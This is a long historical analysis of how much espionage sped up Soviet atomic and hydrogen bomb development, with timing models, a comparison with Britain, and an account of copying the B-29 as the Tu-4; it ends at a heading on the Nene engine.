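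One reply is that checking an answer usually takes less time than finding it. Even if KB-11 had trusted the spies, it would have needed many of the same experiments to build a bomb from Soviet explosives and plutonium. Gordin himself calls one piece of intelligence crucial, the warning that a gun-type bomb would not work with plutonium. If the Soviet designers would have taken long to discover this on their own, the spies very likely saved them some time.

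Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure how much time espionage saved, since Soviet scientists repeated the work independently. He also notes that well-informed generals such as Leslie Groves wanted secrecy to make a rival wait longer and spend more, and did not think it would keep the bomb from other countries forever. Spies could therefore have helped Stalin by freeing scientists and equipment for other jobs, even if the test date had stayed the same.

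| Source | Date | Estimated saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean | 1950 | 1 to 2 years, from Fuchs alone | How much Fuchs knew |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | 1951 | At least 18 months, on the whole program | What the American project would have saved |
| Khariton | About 1993 | 2 or 3 years | His own judgment as designer |
| Holloway | 1994 | Bomb in 1951 or 1952 without intelligence | Strength of Soviet science and engineering |
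| Federation of American Scientists | 1994 | About 2 years | Unnamed "estimates" |
| Gordin | 2009 | Possibly none | Time spent on checking |
| Wellerstein | 2015 | Hard to quantify | Soviet scientists repeated the work |
| Kovalchuk and colleagues | 2025 | About 1 year | History by Kurchatov's old institute |

### A small model of the critical path

A simple model helps to explain how valuable intelligence could save very little time. Suppose that a bomb needs only a finished design and enough plutonium, and that separate teams work on the two at once. When both are ready, it takes two months to make the core, assemble the bomb and test it. Then:

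test date = the later of (design ready, plutonium ready) + 2 months

The RDS-1 design was ready in about January 1949, but the plutonium was not ready until about June, so the test took place in August. Finishing the design in 1947 would not have made the test any earlier.

Now suppose that without espionage the design would have taken *d* months longer and the plutonium *p* months longer. The first five months of delay on the design would not have mattered, so the delay to the test would have been:

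delay = the larger of (*d* − 5) and *p*

| Extra months on the design | Extra months on the plutonium | Delay to the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | None |
| 12 | 0 | 7 months |
| 24 | 0 | 19 months |
| 12 | 12 | 12 months |
| 24 | 12 | 19 months |

Because the design and plutonium teams worked in parallel, saving a year on each would have brought the test forward by one year, not two. Adding up the time saved by each stolen document therefore gives too large a total.

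The warning about the plutonium gun suggests how large *d* might have been. KB-11 took 33 months, from April 1946 to January 1949, to get its implosion design ready. Suppose that without the warning KB-11 had worked on a gun until June 1947 and then needed the same 33 months for implosion. The design would have been ready 14 months later than it was, and the test would have taken place nine months later, in May 1950.

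The designers might easily have learned of the problem later than that. F-1, the small Moscow reactor, ran at such low power that its plutonium would have contained hardly any plutonium-240, the isotope that ruins a gun-type bomb. If they had discovered the problem only in January 1949, with plutonium from the production reactor, the test would have been delayed by 28 months, to December 1951.

Both dates are rough. KB-11 would probably have needed more than 33 months for implosion without Fuchs's description. But some of its work on a gun would have been useful for an implosion bomb, and its physicists might have predicted the trouble with plutonium-240 from theory. The Americans, who had a much larger laboratory, tested an implosion bomb about a year after they gave up the plutonium gun.

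The gap between May 1950 and December 1951 illustrates what Gordin means by uncertainty. Without the warning, the project would have lost less than a year with luck, but it could have lost more than two. If the two outcomes were equally likely, which is only an assumption, the warning would have saved about a year and a half on average.

The date when enriched uranium became available puts a rough limit on the possible delay. Even if Soviet designers had wasted years on a plutonium gun, they could have adapted it to uranium-235 once the enrichment plants had made enough. The Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and a gun-type bomb needs about 50 kilograms, so such a bomb might have been ready in late 1951 or 1952. That agrees with Holloway's estimate. But espionage had also helped the enrichment program by drawing Kurchatov's attention to gaseous diffusion, so without it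 the uranium might have been produced later too.

### The missed Soviet deadlines

The Soviet project missed its original target of 1947 and tested its first bomb six months after the revised deadline of 1 March 1949. Its speed shocked the Americans, but the Soviets considered it well behind schedule, as Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation. He thinks Kurchatov had been too optimistic.

The Soviets could not have met the 1947 date with any design, stolen or not, because their first production reactor did not reach full power until June 1948. A lack of plutonium also caused the last six months of delay. By March 1949 KB-11 had solved its design problems, but the reactor was closed for repairs and the chemists had not yet produced any plutonium metal.

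The design was also about 18 months late, even though the designers had a description of a working bomb. Without one, it would probably have been much later, and the test date could easily have depended on the design instead of on plutonium. The designers may have had five months to spare in 1949 only because of the spies, so the spare time does not show that intelligence about the design was useless.

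The missed deadlines are also a reason for caution about Khariton's estimate. Even with the American design, the project's leaders underestimated by about two years how long they would need. Estimating how long they would have needed without it was harder still, and Khariton, one of those leaders, did so more than 40 years later.

### What the spies did for the plutonium

Espionage helped with plutonium production mainly by showing Kurchatov which route to take. The British papers had pointed him to plutonium by March 1943, more than two years before the Smyth Report publicly described the American reactors.

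He could not do much with this head start, because he lacked the uranium and graphite for a reactor. Without spies, he could still have learned from the Smyth Report in August 1945 that the Americans had produced plutonium in reactors with graphite and water. Gordin says that Groves let the report include only what a well-equipped laboratory could find out on its own within one or two years. By that standard, the American government may have saved the Soviet Union some of the time that people credit to spies.

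The spies supplied less about reactors than about the bomb. Fuchs knew more about producing uranium-235 than about producing plutonium, so the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reasoned in 1951 that Soviet scientists must have worked out the reactors themselves unless someone else had helped. Nunn May was one possible source, since he had visited the wartime reactor laboratory in Chicago three times and understood some of the problems at Hanford. Whatever he passed on, Soviet engineers still had to fix the corrosion and leaks that shut down their own reactor in 1949.

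Intelligence could also have saved time by steering the project away from dead ends, but the Soviet leaders did not always use it that way. They paid for work on several enrichment methods at once, much as the Americans had. Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist on the Special Committee, objected in a letter to Stalin in November 1945. Higgins quotes him as complaining that the project was "merely trying everything the Americans did, instead of finding our own way." Kapitsa thought the American way was long and expensive. He may have been right about the expense, but in a crash program, extra methods need not delay the first bomb as long as they do not take people or materials from the method that succeeds.

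Wellerstein suggests a rough check on how much time the spies saved on reactors. The Americans took 22 months to get from their first experimental reactor to their first large production reactor. He counts 19 months for the Soviet Union, although the dates give a figure closer to 18. If espionage explains the difference, he says, it did not save much. The comparison can be carried on to the first test, and Britain added to it:

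| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | August 1947 |
| First large production reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 | October 1950 |
| First test of a plutonium bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | October 1952 |
| Time from first reactor to test | 31 months | 32 months | 62 months |

Even with the spies' help, the Soviet Union took almost exactly as long as the United States to get from its first reactor to its first test. The spies may still have saved time. The Americans had plenty of uranium and an industry that the war had not damaged, so without espionage the Soviet project might well have been slower than theirs.

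### Britain had the knowledge and finished later

Some British scientists had helped develop the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, so Britain did not need to steal the design. One of them, Fuchs, headed theoretical physics after the war at Harwell, Britain's main atomic research laboratory.

In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most American cooperation, so Britain had to build its own plants. Its government decided to make a bomb in January 1947 and tested one off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. Like RDS-1, it was a plutonium implosion bomb. Britain took five years and nine months from that decision to the test, compared with the Soviet Union's four years from Stalin's decree of August 1945.

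The British knew the design better than the Soviets could from stolen papers, because they had done part of the work and had brought home know-how as well as documents. But they still had to wait for plutonium. Their first production reactor, at Windscale in northwest England, did not start until October 1950, and they made their first plutonium metal in 1952.

Britain had Los Alamos veterans who knew the bomb's design, yet it took longer than the Soviet Union to build one. This suggests that espionage was probably not the main reason for the Soviet Union's speed. Stalin put hundreds of thousands of people to work on the bomb, many of them prisoners, while the British government spent far less and had many other demands on its engineers. Knowledge of the design may still have been valuable, since Britain might have needed even longer without those veterans.

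### Why American forecasts are a poor baseline

Another way to estimate the saving is to compare the test date with the dates Americans had predicted. Most forecasters did not explicitly allow for espionage, so their dates might seem to show when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without it.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Expected date | Compared with August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | Autumn 1945 | Spring 1948 | More than a year too early |
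| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest | At least 2 years too late |
| CIA | July 1948 | Probably mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years too late |

The difference between a forecast and the date of the first Soviet test does not measure how much time espionage saved. Langmuir's forecast was more than a year too early, so by that measure the spies would have delayed the bomb. The forecasters disagreed because they made different assumptions about the Soviet Union and about how hard it was to build a bomb. Groves, an engineer, thought the factories were the hard part and had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Many of the physicists thought the bomb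 was mainly a physics problem, and they knew how good their Soviet colleagues were.

Groves's estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb varied. Gordin recounts that in September 1945 Groves allowed three years for the science and five for the industrial work if the Soviet Union made a major effort. In October he said 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate it would take 15 to 20 years if the Soviet Union worked in complete secrecy. He based this partly on his control of nearly all the world's known uranium, which he could not mention in public because it was secret.

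The CIA's forecast of the first Soviet bomb became less accurate as its analysts studied the question. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

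The CIA's forecast was too late mainly because it underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. Its analysts knew that the Soviet Union had spies and German scientists, but they thought the lack of rich ore would cancel any advantage from either. If they had known how much uranium the Saxon mines would yield, they would have forecast an earlier date, whether or not the Soviets had spies. British intelligence made much the same assumption about uranium, but its forecast of January 1951 was closer.

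The analysts also based their timetable on the American project. As Steury points out, this ignored everything that made the job easier the second time, including the information the Americans had published and the certainty that a bomb would work. The gap of nearly four years between the CIA's date and the actual test therefore reflects these advantages as well as espionage.

Bethe and Seitz's forecast of about 1951 looks better because it matches the early end of Holloway's range. They considered each country's motives, scientific talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium. But their five-year estimate was a general one, in an article that also covered France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland, so it is weak evidence about the Soviet Union in particular.

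Many forecasters did not specify whether having a bomb meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile that could threaten American cities. Some said in 1945 that a Soviet bomb was five years away and were still saying so in 1948. A first test could come long before a stockpile. Khariton suggested to Higgins that a shortage of plutonium left the Soviet Union with no bombs between its tests of 1949 and 1951. That is hard to reconcile with estimates that its first production reactor had made enough plutonium for about five bombs by the end of 1949.

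### Hiroshima without the spies

Stalin would have learned about Hiroshima even without spies in the West. A fair estimate of the time espionage saved therefore has to assume that the American bombings still happened and that he still ordered the crash program in August 1945. Otherwise it would credit espionage with a decision that almost four years of spy reports had not led him to make.

According to Gordin, the bombings also showed Soviet scientists that a bomb was possible, a question the Americans had not resolved until about 1943. After August 1945, Soviet scientists could attribute a failed experiment to a mistake in their own work rather than to a flaw in the whole idea.

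The explosions of 1945 made the stolen plans more valuable, so the effects of the spying and the bombings are not completely separate. Khariton told Higgins that in 1945 the few physicists who had seen the plans argued about whether to use them. They were already working on their own design and did not want to drop it for an untested American one. The New Mexico test and the attacks on Japan ended the argument. Without the plans, Soviet physicists would have learned from the explosions that a bomb could work, but not how to build one.

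Spies' reports helped restart Soviet uranium work in 1942, so when Stalin expanded the program after Hiroshima, Kurchatov already had a laboratory, a staff and a cyclotron. If he had started from nothing in autumn 1945, he would have lost some useful experience. But he could have hired his physicists while Nikolaus Riehl was still setting up the uranium metal plant at Elektrostal, and the F-1 reactor could not start until that plant delivered its fuel.

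## Espionage and the Soviet hydrogen bomb

Soviet designers copied their first atomic bomb from one the Americans had already exploded, but the hydrogen bomb that Klaus Fuchs described to them in 1948 had never been built and would not have worked.

A hydrogen bomb gets some of its energy from fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join to form heavier ones. The usual fuels are deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel one another and fuse only at very high temperatures, so designers use an atomic bomb to start the reaction.

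### The design that Fuchs passed on

The physicist Edward Teller had promoted one American design, later called the "classical Super," since 1942. An atomic bomb would ignite one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, and the reaction would spread to the other end. Some tritium near the bomb would make ignition easier. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) explain in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that the design was attractive because its builders could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium.

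But calculations kept indicating that the burning deuterium would lose too much energy to keep the reaction going, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super*. German Goncharov writes in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (1997) that by the end of 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, Enrico Fermi and others had shown that the design would fail, and that John von Neumann had confirmed it on an early computer. Goncharov worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb at KB-11 and later used Russian archives that were closed to foreign historians.

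Moscow had an outline of the classical Super by September 1945. That December Zeldovich presented a Soviet report on setting off a cylinder of deuterium, and in June 1946 he and a few theorists in Moscow began to study whether the design could work. Soviet physicists called it the Tube.

Fuchs met his Soviet contact, Aleksandr Feklisov, in London in September 1947 and told him that Fermi and Teller had in effect proved that the superbomb would work. Feklisov was not a physicist and could report the details only roughly. On 13 March 1948 Fuchs gave him documents with a detailed description and experimental data. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* points out that the documents included calculations showing that the tritium mixture near the atomic bomb would ignite, but only an assumption that the reaction would then spread through the rest of the deuterium, the step at which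 the design failed.

Fuchs had left Los Alamos in June 1946, so his papers described American thinking that was almost two years old. By the time the Americans found out the design was wrong, he was in a British prison and could not pass on the correction.

### Zeldovich's group and Tamm's group

Stalin, Molotov and Beria received a Russian translation of the papers on 20 April 1948. They took it as evidence that the Americans might be making great progress. On 10 June the government ordered the Physics Institute of the Academy of Sciences to set up a second group under the theorist Igor Tamm within 48 hours. The same order gave one of its members, the 27-year-old Andrei Sakharov, a separate room to live in.

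| | Zeldovich's group | Tamm's group |
|---|---|---|
| Started | June 1946 | June 1948 |
| Task | Find out whether deuterium would burn in the Tube | Check and refine the calculations of Zeldovich's group |
| Access to Fuchs's 1948 papers | Zeldovich only at first; Kompaneets from March 1950 | None at first; Tamm from March 1950 |
| Main result | Proof, by early 1954, that the Tube would not work | The layered bomb, tested in August 1953 |

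Sakharov thought of an alternative in September and October 1948, while analyzing the other group's results. He proposed alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Neutrons from the fusion reactions would split uranium in the neighboring layers, and the heated uranium would squeeze the fuel and make it burn faster. His colleagues called the design the Sloika, after a layered pastry. A few months later Vitaly Ginzburg, another member of Sakharov's group, suggested lithium-6 deuteride as the fuel. It is a solid, so unlike liquid deuterium it needs no refrigeration, and it produces tritium during the explosion.

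Teller had proposed a similar layered bomb, the Alarm Clock, at the end of August 1946, more than two months after Fuchs left Los Alamos. Soviet intelligence received a report in October 1947 that mentioned lithium as a fuel, and Goncharov thinks it may have reflected Teller's work. Nobody has shown that Tamm's group saw the report. An American magazine had also suggested in July 1948 that a bomb might combine deuterium with plutonium, though it did not mention layers.

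The group did receive stolen data on one subject, how readily deuterium and tritium fuse. It needed the data to judge Ginzburg's fuel, and no one in the Soviet Union had measured it. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm see the figures from the intelligence papers. Two officials advised against showing the papers to "extra people" but agreed to send the figures without naming the source, and Tamm received them on 27 April. Ginzburg had assumed that tritium fused with deuterium no faster than deuterium did with itself. The real figure was many tens of times higher, which made his fuel look much better. The American journal *Physical Review* had published similar data on 15 April, so espionage saved the group little more than the time the journal would have taken to reach Moscow.

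### How good a natural experiment was it?

Zeldovich, who had the stolen papers, spent years on a design that failed, while Sakharov's group, which did not have them, took about four months to invent one that worked. This is good evidence that Sakharov's design did not come from Fuchs, but much weaker evidence that the papers misled Zeldovich.

Zeldovich's group had already been studying the Tube for almost two years when the 1948 papers arrived. Earlier intelligence may have suggested the idea, but the papers could only have encouraged him to continue. His colleagues in Moscow were not allowed to read them until March 1950, when Beria had them shown to one of the group, A. S. Kompaneets. Zeldovich was also helping to design RDS-1, so he could not give the hydrogen bomb his full attention.

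Espionage also influenced Tamm's group, which was set up because of Fuchs's papers. Its first assignment was to check calculations for a design that Soviet spies had described in 1945. Sakharov could start from two years of another team's work and look for a way around its difficulties. In June 1949 he visited KB-11 and saw the layout of RDS-1. Goncharov writes that this encouraged the group to concentrate on a layered sphere that conventional explosives would compress. So the practical form of Sakharov's own idea came partly from the American atomic bomb that Fuchs had described.

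The groups also had different members, and two groups are too few to separate the effect of the papers from that of Sakharov's talent. If the government had given Sakharov the papers and asked him to build the Tube, he might still have thought of the layers. The Americans worked without stolen papers and spent about eight years on the classical Super before they proved it would fail.

### The layered bomb

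In June 1949 a conference at KB-11 recommended work on both designs, but Beria did nothing until President Harry Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb. Beria then asked for draft decrees, and Stalin approved both projects within a month. The layered bomb came first. The government wanted it to yield one megaton, equal to a million tons of conventional explosive, and weigh no more than five tons.

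KB-11 was supposed to test a smaller model in June 1952 but did not do so until 12 August 1953, according to Goncharov in *The Race Accelerates*. The device yielded about 400 kilotons, 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. The designers had predicted 200 to 400 kilotons. It weighed about 4.5 tons, and an aircraft could carry it.

American experts were reluctant to call the layered bomb a hydrogen bomb. A panel led by Hans Bethe analyzed its fallout and concluded that fusion had supplied no more than 20 percent of its energy, according to the Nuclear Museum. But the first American two-stage device got about the same share from fusion, as Wellerstein and Geist point out. The layered bomb's more serious weakness was that conventional explosives could not compress a much larger version well enough. The Soviet government still ordered a more powerful one in November 1953, on Sakharov's recommendation.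 Its designers eventually predicted that it would yield 1.8 megatons, but they never tested it.

Khariton reported in December 1950 that the Tube's tritium mixture would ignite and could set off the main charge, provided that the reaction spread through the deuterium. Theorists from five institutes took until the end of 1953 to establish that it would not. This work does not seem to have much delayed the layered bomb, which had priority and its own team, but it occupied some of the country's best physicists for three years after the Americans had found the answer.

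### The useful idea in Fuchs's papers

In May 1952 Bethe argued in a letter to Gordon Dean of the Atomic Energy Commission that if the Russians had based a program on Fuchs's information, "it must have led to the same failure." Teller disagreed. He feared that Fuchs had also told them about radiation implosion, the use of radiation from an atomic bomb to compress fusion fuel.

Bethe was right about the Tube, but Teller's suspicion was also correct. In May 1946 Fuchs and von Neumann had applied for a patent on a way to ignite the classical Super by radiation implosion, and Fuchs included it in the papers of March 1948. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Fuchs later denied this to the FBI. De Geer (2018) recalls in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that the intelligence veteran Vladimir Barkovsky showed sketches of the patented design at a conference in 1996.

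The Soviet designers expected that a shock wave could ignite the tritium mixture more simply, so they kept Fuchs's method as a backup and did not analyze it. The Americans also overlooked its wider use until early 1951, when Ulam proposed using one bomb to compress a separate fusion charge and Teller suggested using radiation to do the compressing. A two-stage bomb of this kind can be far more powerful than a layered bomb that relies on conventional explosives.

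| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the classical Super begins | 1942 | 1946 |
| Theorists show that it will fail | End of 1950 | End of 1953 |
| Designers find the two-stage method | Early 1951 | March or April 1954 |
| First two-stage test | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 |

In both countries, the better idea came within a few months of the proof that the old one would fail. De Geer thinks the Soviet delay came from Sakharov's preoccupation with his layered bomb. The 1953 order for a larger version did distract the theorists. But Wellerstein and Geist argue that the layered bomb also led to the two-stage one, since designers could get most of a second stage by removing its conventional explosives and compressing it with an atomic bomb. The project was also already producing lithium-6 deuteride for the layered bomb, so fuel was ready for the new design.

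In January 1949 Sakharov had briefly suggested compressing his layers with a second nuclear charge, but he did not return to the idea for five years. On 14 January 1954 he and Zeldovich sent Khariton a sketch of a two-stage bomb. They expected hot gas from the atomic bomb to do the compressing, and they explicitly left out the early moments of the explosion, when most of the energy is radiation. By April KB-11's theorists had realized that they could use the radiation instead.

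An aircraft dropped the resulting bomb, RDS-37, over the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan on 22 November 1955. It yielded 1.6 megatons. The designers had cut its yield by about half to protect people nearby. The full version would have yielded about three megatons, according to *Sakharov's turning point* (Wellerstein, 2014).

### Did the Soviet designers find the two-stage method themselves?

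Early in November 1955 Kurchatov, Khariton, the chief of the general staff and the minister for the atomic industry wrote to the party leadership about the coming test. According to Holloway's account to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, they said they did not know whether the Americans had come up with the same principle, but thought they probably had, judging by the power of the American explosions. Ordinary designers might have used stolen information without knowing it, as Ginzburg did in 1949. But Kurchatov and Khariton had been reading the intelligence on the bomb for years, and it is hard to see why they would have misled the leadership in a secret letter.

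The sketch of January 1954 supports the same conclusion. If the Soviet Union had possessed the American two-stage design by then, its leading theorists would hardly have proposed the wrong means of compression. But Zeldovich had seen Fuchs's papers in 1948 and may have remembered their use of radiation when he was looking for a way to compress a second stage. The documents are therefore good evidence that nobody gave Moscow the American design of 1951, but they do not rule out that Fuchs's papers contributed to the Soviet discovery.

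Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American weapons program, claimed in *The Nuclear Express* that a spy at Los Alamos had given the Soviets the secret of the hydrogen bomb. *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (Physics Today, 2008) reported that historians found their case sketchy but worth investigating. Wellerstein and Geist reply that if a spy had supplied the idea, Soviet security officials would have gladly taken the credit from Sakharov after he became a dissident. The officials' silence suggests there was no such spy, though an intelligence service may also keep quiet to protect a source.

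Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews proposed an older theory in 1990, arguing that Soviet scientists could have learned about the compression without a spy, by analyzing fallout from Mike, the American two-stage test of November 1952. A Russian journal translated their article to prompt a response from Soviet weapons designers, and five years later it published *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*, a history by Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996).

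The theory is physically plausible. Fallout can reveal whether fission and fusion began close together or in separate places, according to the History News Network, and Bethe's panel used it to work out that the Soviet bomb of 1953 had a single stage. But the Soviet Union seems to have learned very little about Mike. Holloway cites a memorandum written to Georgy Malenkov after Stalin's death in March 1953 that expresses doubt about whether Mike was a fusion explosion and shows no knowledge of its power, about ten megatons. Scientists who did not know these basic facts could not have worked out how strongly the fuel had been compressed.

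By the spring of 1954 Soviet aircraft were collecting debris over China and the Soviet Union. Analysis of the debris showed that Bravo, the American test of 1 March 1954, had involved fusion, but Holloway says it did not reveal the design.

Bravo's yield was more informative. At 15 megatons, it was more than eight times what KB-11 later expected from its largest layered bomb. According to Goncharov, the Soviet designers had just proved that the Tube would not work and knew that a layered bomb could not be that powerful, so they concluded that the Americans must have found a way to make a two-stage bomb. They could not tell from the yield that radiation did the compressing. Six weeks before Bravo, they had sketched a two-stage bomb with serious doubts that it would work and little enthusiasm for trying, but after Bravo they knew that one could be built.

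## How the Tu-4 bomber and the Nene jet engine were copied

An atomic bomb was of little military use to the Soviet Union without an aircraft that could carry it to a distant target. By the spring of 1945 the Soviet air force had perhaps 32 serviceable four-engine bombers of its own, all of an outdated type, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. The United States had refused to supply its B-29, the most advanced bomber of the war, under Lend-Lease.

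On 29 July 1944 an American crew returning from a raid on Manchuria landed a B-29 named Ramp Tramp at Vladivostok. The crew expected to repair it, refuel and go home. Two more B-29s landed there that year, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was still at peace with Japan and did not want to provoke it by helping American bombers, so it interned the men and the aircraft. It later let the crews leave secretly through Iran but kept the planes.

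Semyon Reidel, a navy test pilot who knew English, studied Ramp Tramp with a dictionary and the manuals left on board. He and his technicians relabeled every switch, and Reidel flew the plane in January 1945. The navy's enthusiastic reports encouraged Stalin, who ordered an exact copy on 22 June 1945. He assigned the job to Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known designer of large aircraft, and gave him two years to finish it. Tupolev had to abandon his own long-range bomber, Aircraft 64.

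### What a finished machine reveals

Tupolev did not have Boeing's drawings, so his engineers had to work backward from the parts. *Tu-4 BULL*, a fact sheet from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that a defector later claimed the Soviet Union had obtained some B-29 blueprints in 1943, but these were only partial sets.

Measuring a part does not reveal its tolerance, the range of sizes the designer was willing to accept. If an American drawing allows holes between 20.00 and 20.04 millimeters wide and pins between 19.94 and 19.98, any pin will fit any hole. An engineer who measures a single pair might find a hole of 20.00 and a pin of 19.98. If he then allows his own factory to vary by 0.02 millimeters either way, it will make some holes of 19.98 and some pins of 20.00, and those pins will not fit those holes. A second aircraft helps, but two or three examples still show only part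 of the range. Alloys are even harder to copy, because chemical analysis does not easily show how the maker heated, rolled and cooled them.

Copying lets engineers skip most design decisions. Tupolev did not have to choose the shape of the Tu-4's wing or worry about whether the bomber would fly. This was also the practical reason Stalin insisted on an exact copy. A heavier part may need a stronger support, which adds more weight and may require changes elsewhere, until the engineers are designing a new aircraft.

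### Taking the B-29 apart

Engineers dismantled one of the three bombers, the *General H. H. Arnold Special*, in the only hangar at Moscow's Central Airfield large enough to hold it. They kept a second on the ground as a reference, and pilots flew the third, *Ramp Tramp*, to train and to collect flight data. On his first inspection, in July 1945, Tupolev got stuck in the narrow tunnel between the crew compartments and joked that the Americans must not feed their airmen properly.

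Walter Boyne, a former director of the National Air and Space Museum, describes the procedure in *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009). Workers removed the parts in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order. They measured, weighed, photographed and wrote a description of each one, while specialists identified its material. Tupolev's bureau then assigned each part to an organization to reproduce.

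The bomber had about 105,000 parts. A thousand draftsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings, and the work involved 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes. Tupolev arranged for each ministry to name a senior official, often a deputy minister, to explain any late or faulty part to Beria. A dispatcher filled out four cards for every part on order. Tupolev also displayed the main assemblies on two floors of his bureau, each with the name of the person responsible for it, and had telephone lines there to the factories.

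Fear of Beria's police led to some pointless copying. Engineers reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact color of the interior paint, and they needed a senior general's permission to use Soviet parachutes. Leonid Kerber, a radio specialist who worked closely with Tupolev, told Smithsonian magazine in 1991 that copying such details protected the team from being accused of ignoring Stalin's instructions. Tupolev was more willing to depart from the original where an exact copy would have caused serious problems.

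### Parts that would not copy

The aluminum skin was an early problem. Its standard thickness on the B-29 was 1/16 of an inch, or 1.5875 millimeters, which Soviet mills could not produce. A small difference matters because the weight of a sheet rises in proportion to its thickness, while its resistance to bending rises with the cube of its thickness:

(1.5 ÷ 1.5875)³ ≈ 0.84

(1.8 ÷ 1.5875)³ ≈ 1.46

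A sheet 1.5 millimeters thick would have been 6 percent lighter than Boeing's but 16 percent less stiff. At 1.8 millimeters, it would have been 46 percent stiffer but 13 percent heavier. Engineers could not simply round every sheet up or down, so they calculated how strong each piece had to be and used thicknesses from 0.8 to 1.8 millimeters. They also accepted smaller safety margins than Soviet rules required. The finished bomber weighed about 340 kilograms, or less than 1 percent, more than a B-29.

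Some other equipment differed more obviously from the original:

| Part | Difficulty | What the Tu-4 used |
|---|---|---|
| Engines | Copying the American engine would have taken time, and a Soviet one was available | The ASh-73TK, designed by Arkady Shvetsov |
| Guns | The Soviet air force had a more powerful gun | 23-millimeter cannon instead of .50-caliber machine guns |
| Radio | A newer American model was available | The type fitted to Lend-Lease B-25 bombers |
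| Equipment for identifying friendly aircraft | The American system was no use to Soviet forces | A Soviet system |
| Tires | They were too large for Soviet factories to make | American-type tires that agents bought as war surplus in the West |

Shvetsov had developed the Tu-4's engine from an older American engine that the Soviet Union had built under license, and according to FAS it kept the B-29's turbocompressor, magneto and heat-resistant bearings. It produced 2,300 horsepower, slightly more than the B-29's engine, but it overheated at first. B-29 engines were notorious for catching fire, and Vladimir Rigmant, the director of the Tupolev Museum, said in CBS News' *Piece By Piece* that "our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones."

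The gun controls seemed even further beyond Soviet industry. The B-29's gunners sat in pressurized compartments and aimed remote turrets through analog computers, which allowed one gunner to take over another's guns. A team under the engineer I. I. Toropov nevertheless reproduced the system and adapted it to the Soviet cannon, which surprised both Tupolev and Western observers.

### What the Tu-4 was worth

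The first Tu-4 left the factory at Kazan on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May, 23 months after Stalin's order. At an air show near Moscow that August, Western observers saw three Tu-4s and assumed they were the interned B-29s. When a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version called the Tu-70, the observers realized that the Soviets had copied the bomber. The Tu-70 was airworthy only because mechanics had fitted it with parts from the dismantled American plane.

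After the Tu-4 first flew, test pilots dealt with runaway propellers, engine fires and landing gear that would not extend. Testing continued into 1949, when bomber units began to receive the aircraft. The Soviet Union built 847 before production ended in 1952.

Boeing took about two years to get from the army's order for prototypes in 1940 to the B-29's first flight in 1942. Tupolev's team took almost as long to copy the bomber, but the first Tu-4 came from a production line, and Soviet industry started much further behind. A more useful comparison is with Aircraft 64, which Tupolev believed could carry more and fly farther than the B-29. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, however, Aircraft 64 was behind schedule and lacked essential navigation and bombing equipment. Soviet suppliers would have had to develop that equipment without an American example, so copying the B-29 probably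 saved time, though nobody can say how much.

Boyne argues that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered nuclear weapons for many years. A modified Tu-4 with a heated bomb bay made the first Soviet drop of an atomic bomb on 18 October 1951. The Tu-16 jet bomber began to replace the Tu-4 in 1954. Without the Tu-4, the delay would have been about three years if the Tu-16 had still arrived in 1954. But the Tu-16 might well have come later, since Tupolev's bureau and its suppliers had learned a good deal from the Tu-4.

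Tu-4s posed a limited threat to the United States, even with refueling equipment, which few of them had. They could reach New York or Chicago only on a one-way flight. They were also too slow to escape jet fighters, as became clear in Korea, where Soviet-built MiG-15s shot down American B-29s. Tupolev enlarged the design into the Tu-85, which had nearly double the range and first flew in 1951. The government canceled it in favor of the much faster Tu-95.

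The longer-lasting benefit may have been to the suppliers. Soviet factories had built simple aircraft in huge numbers with unskilled workers, but they often failed to match the quality of a prototype. For the Tu-4 they had to meet Boeing's standards for plastics, instruments, electronics and thousands of small fittings. Smithsonian magazine credits the project with modernizing the whole industry and says Sergei Korolev later used Tupolev's system of responsible officials in the space program. Much of this account comes from Kerber and other admirers of Tupolev, and the industry would have had to modernize for jet aircraft in any case. But probably nothing else would have made 900 organizations do so at once, with a working example of every part to check their products against.

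### Buying the Nene

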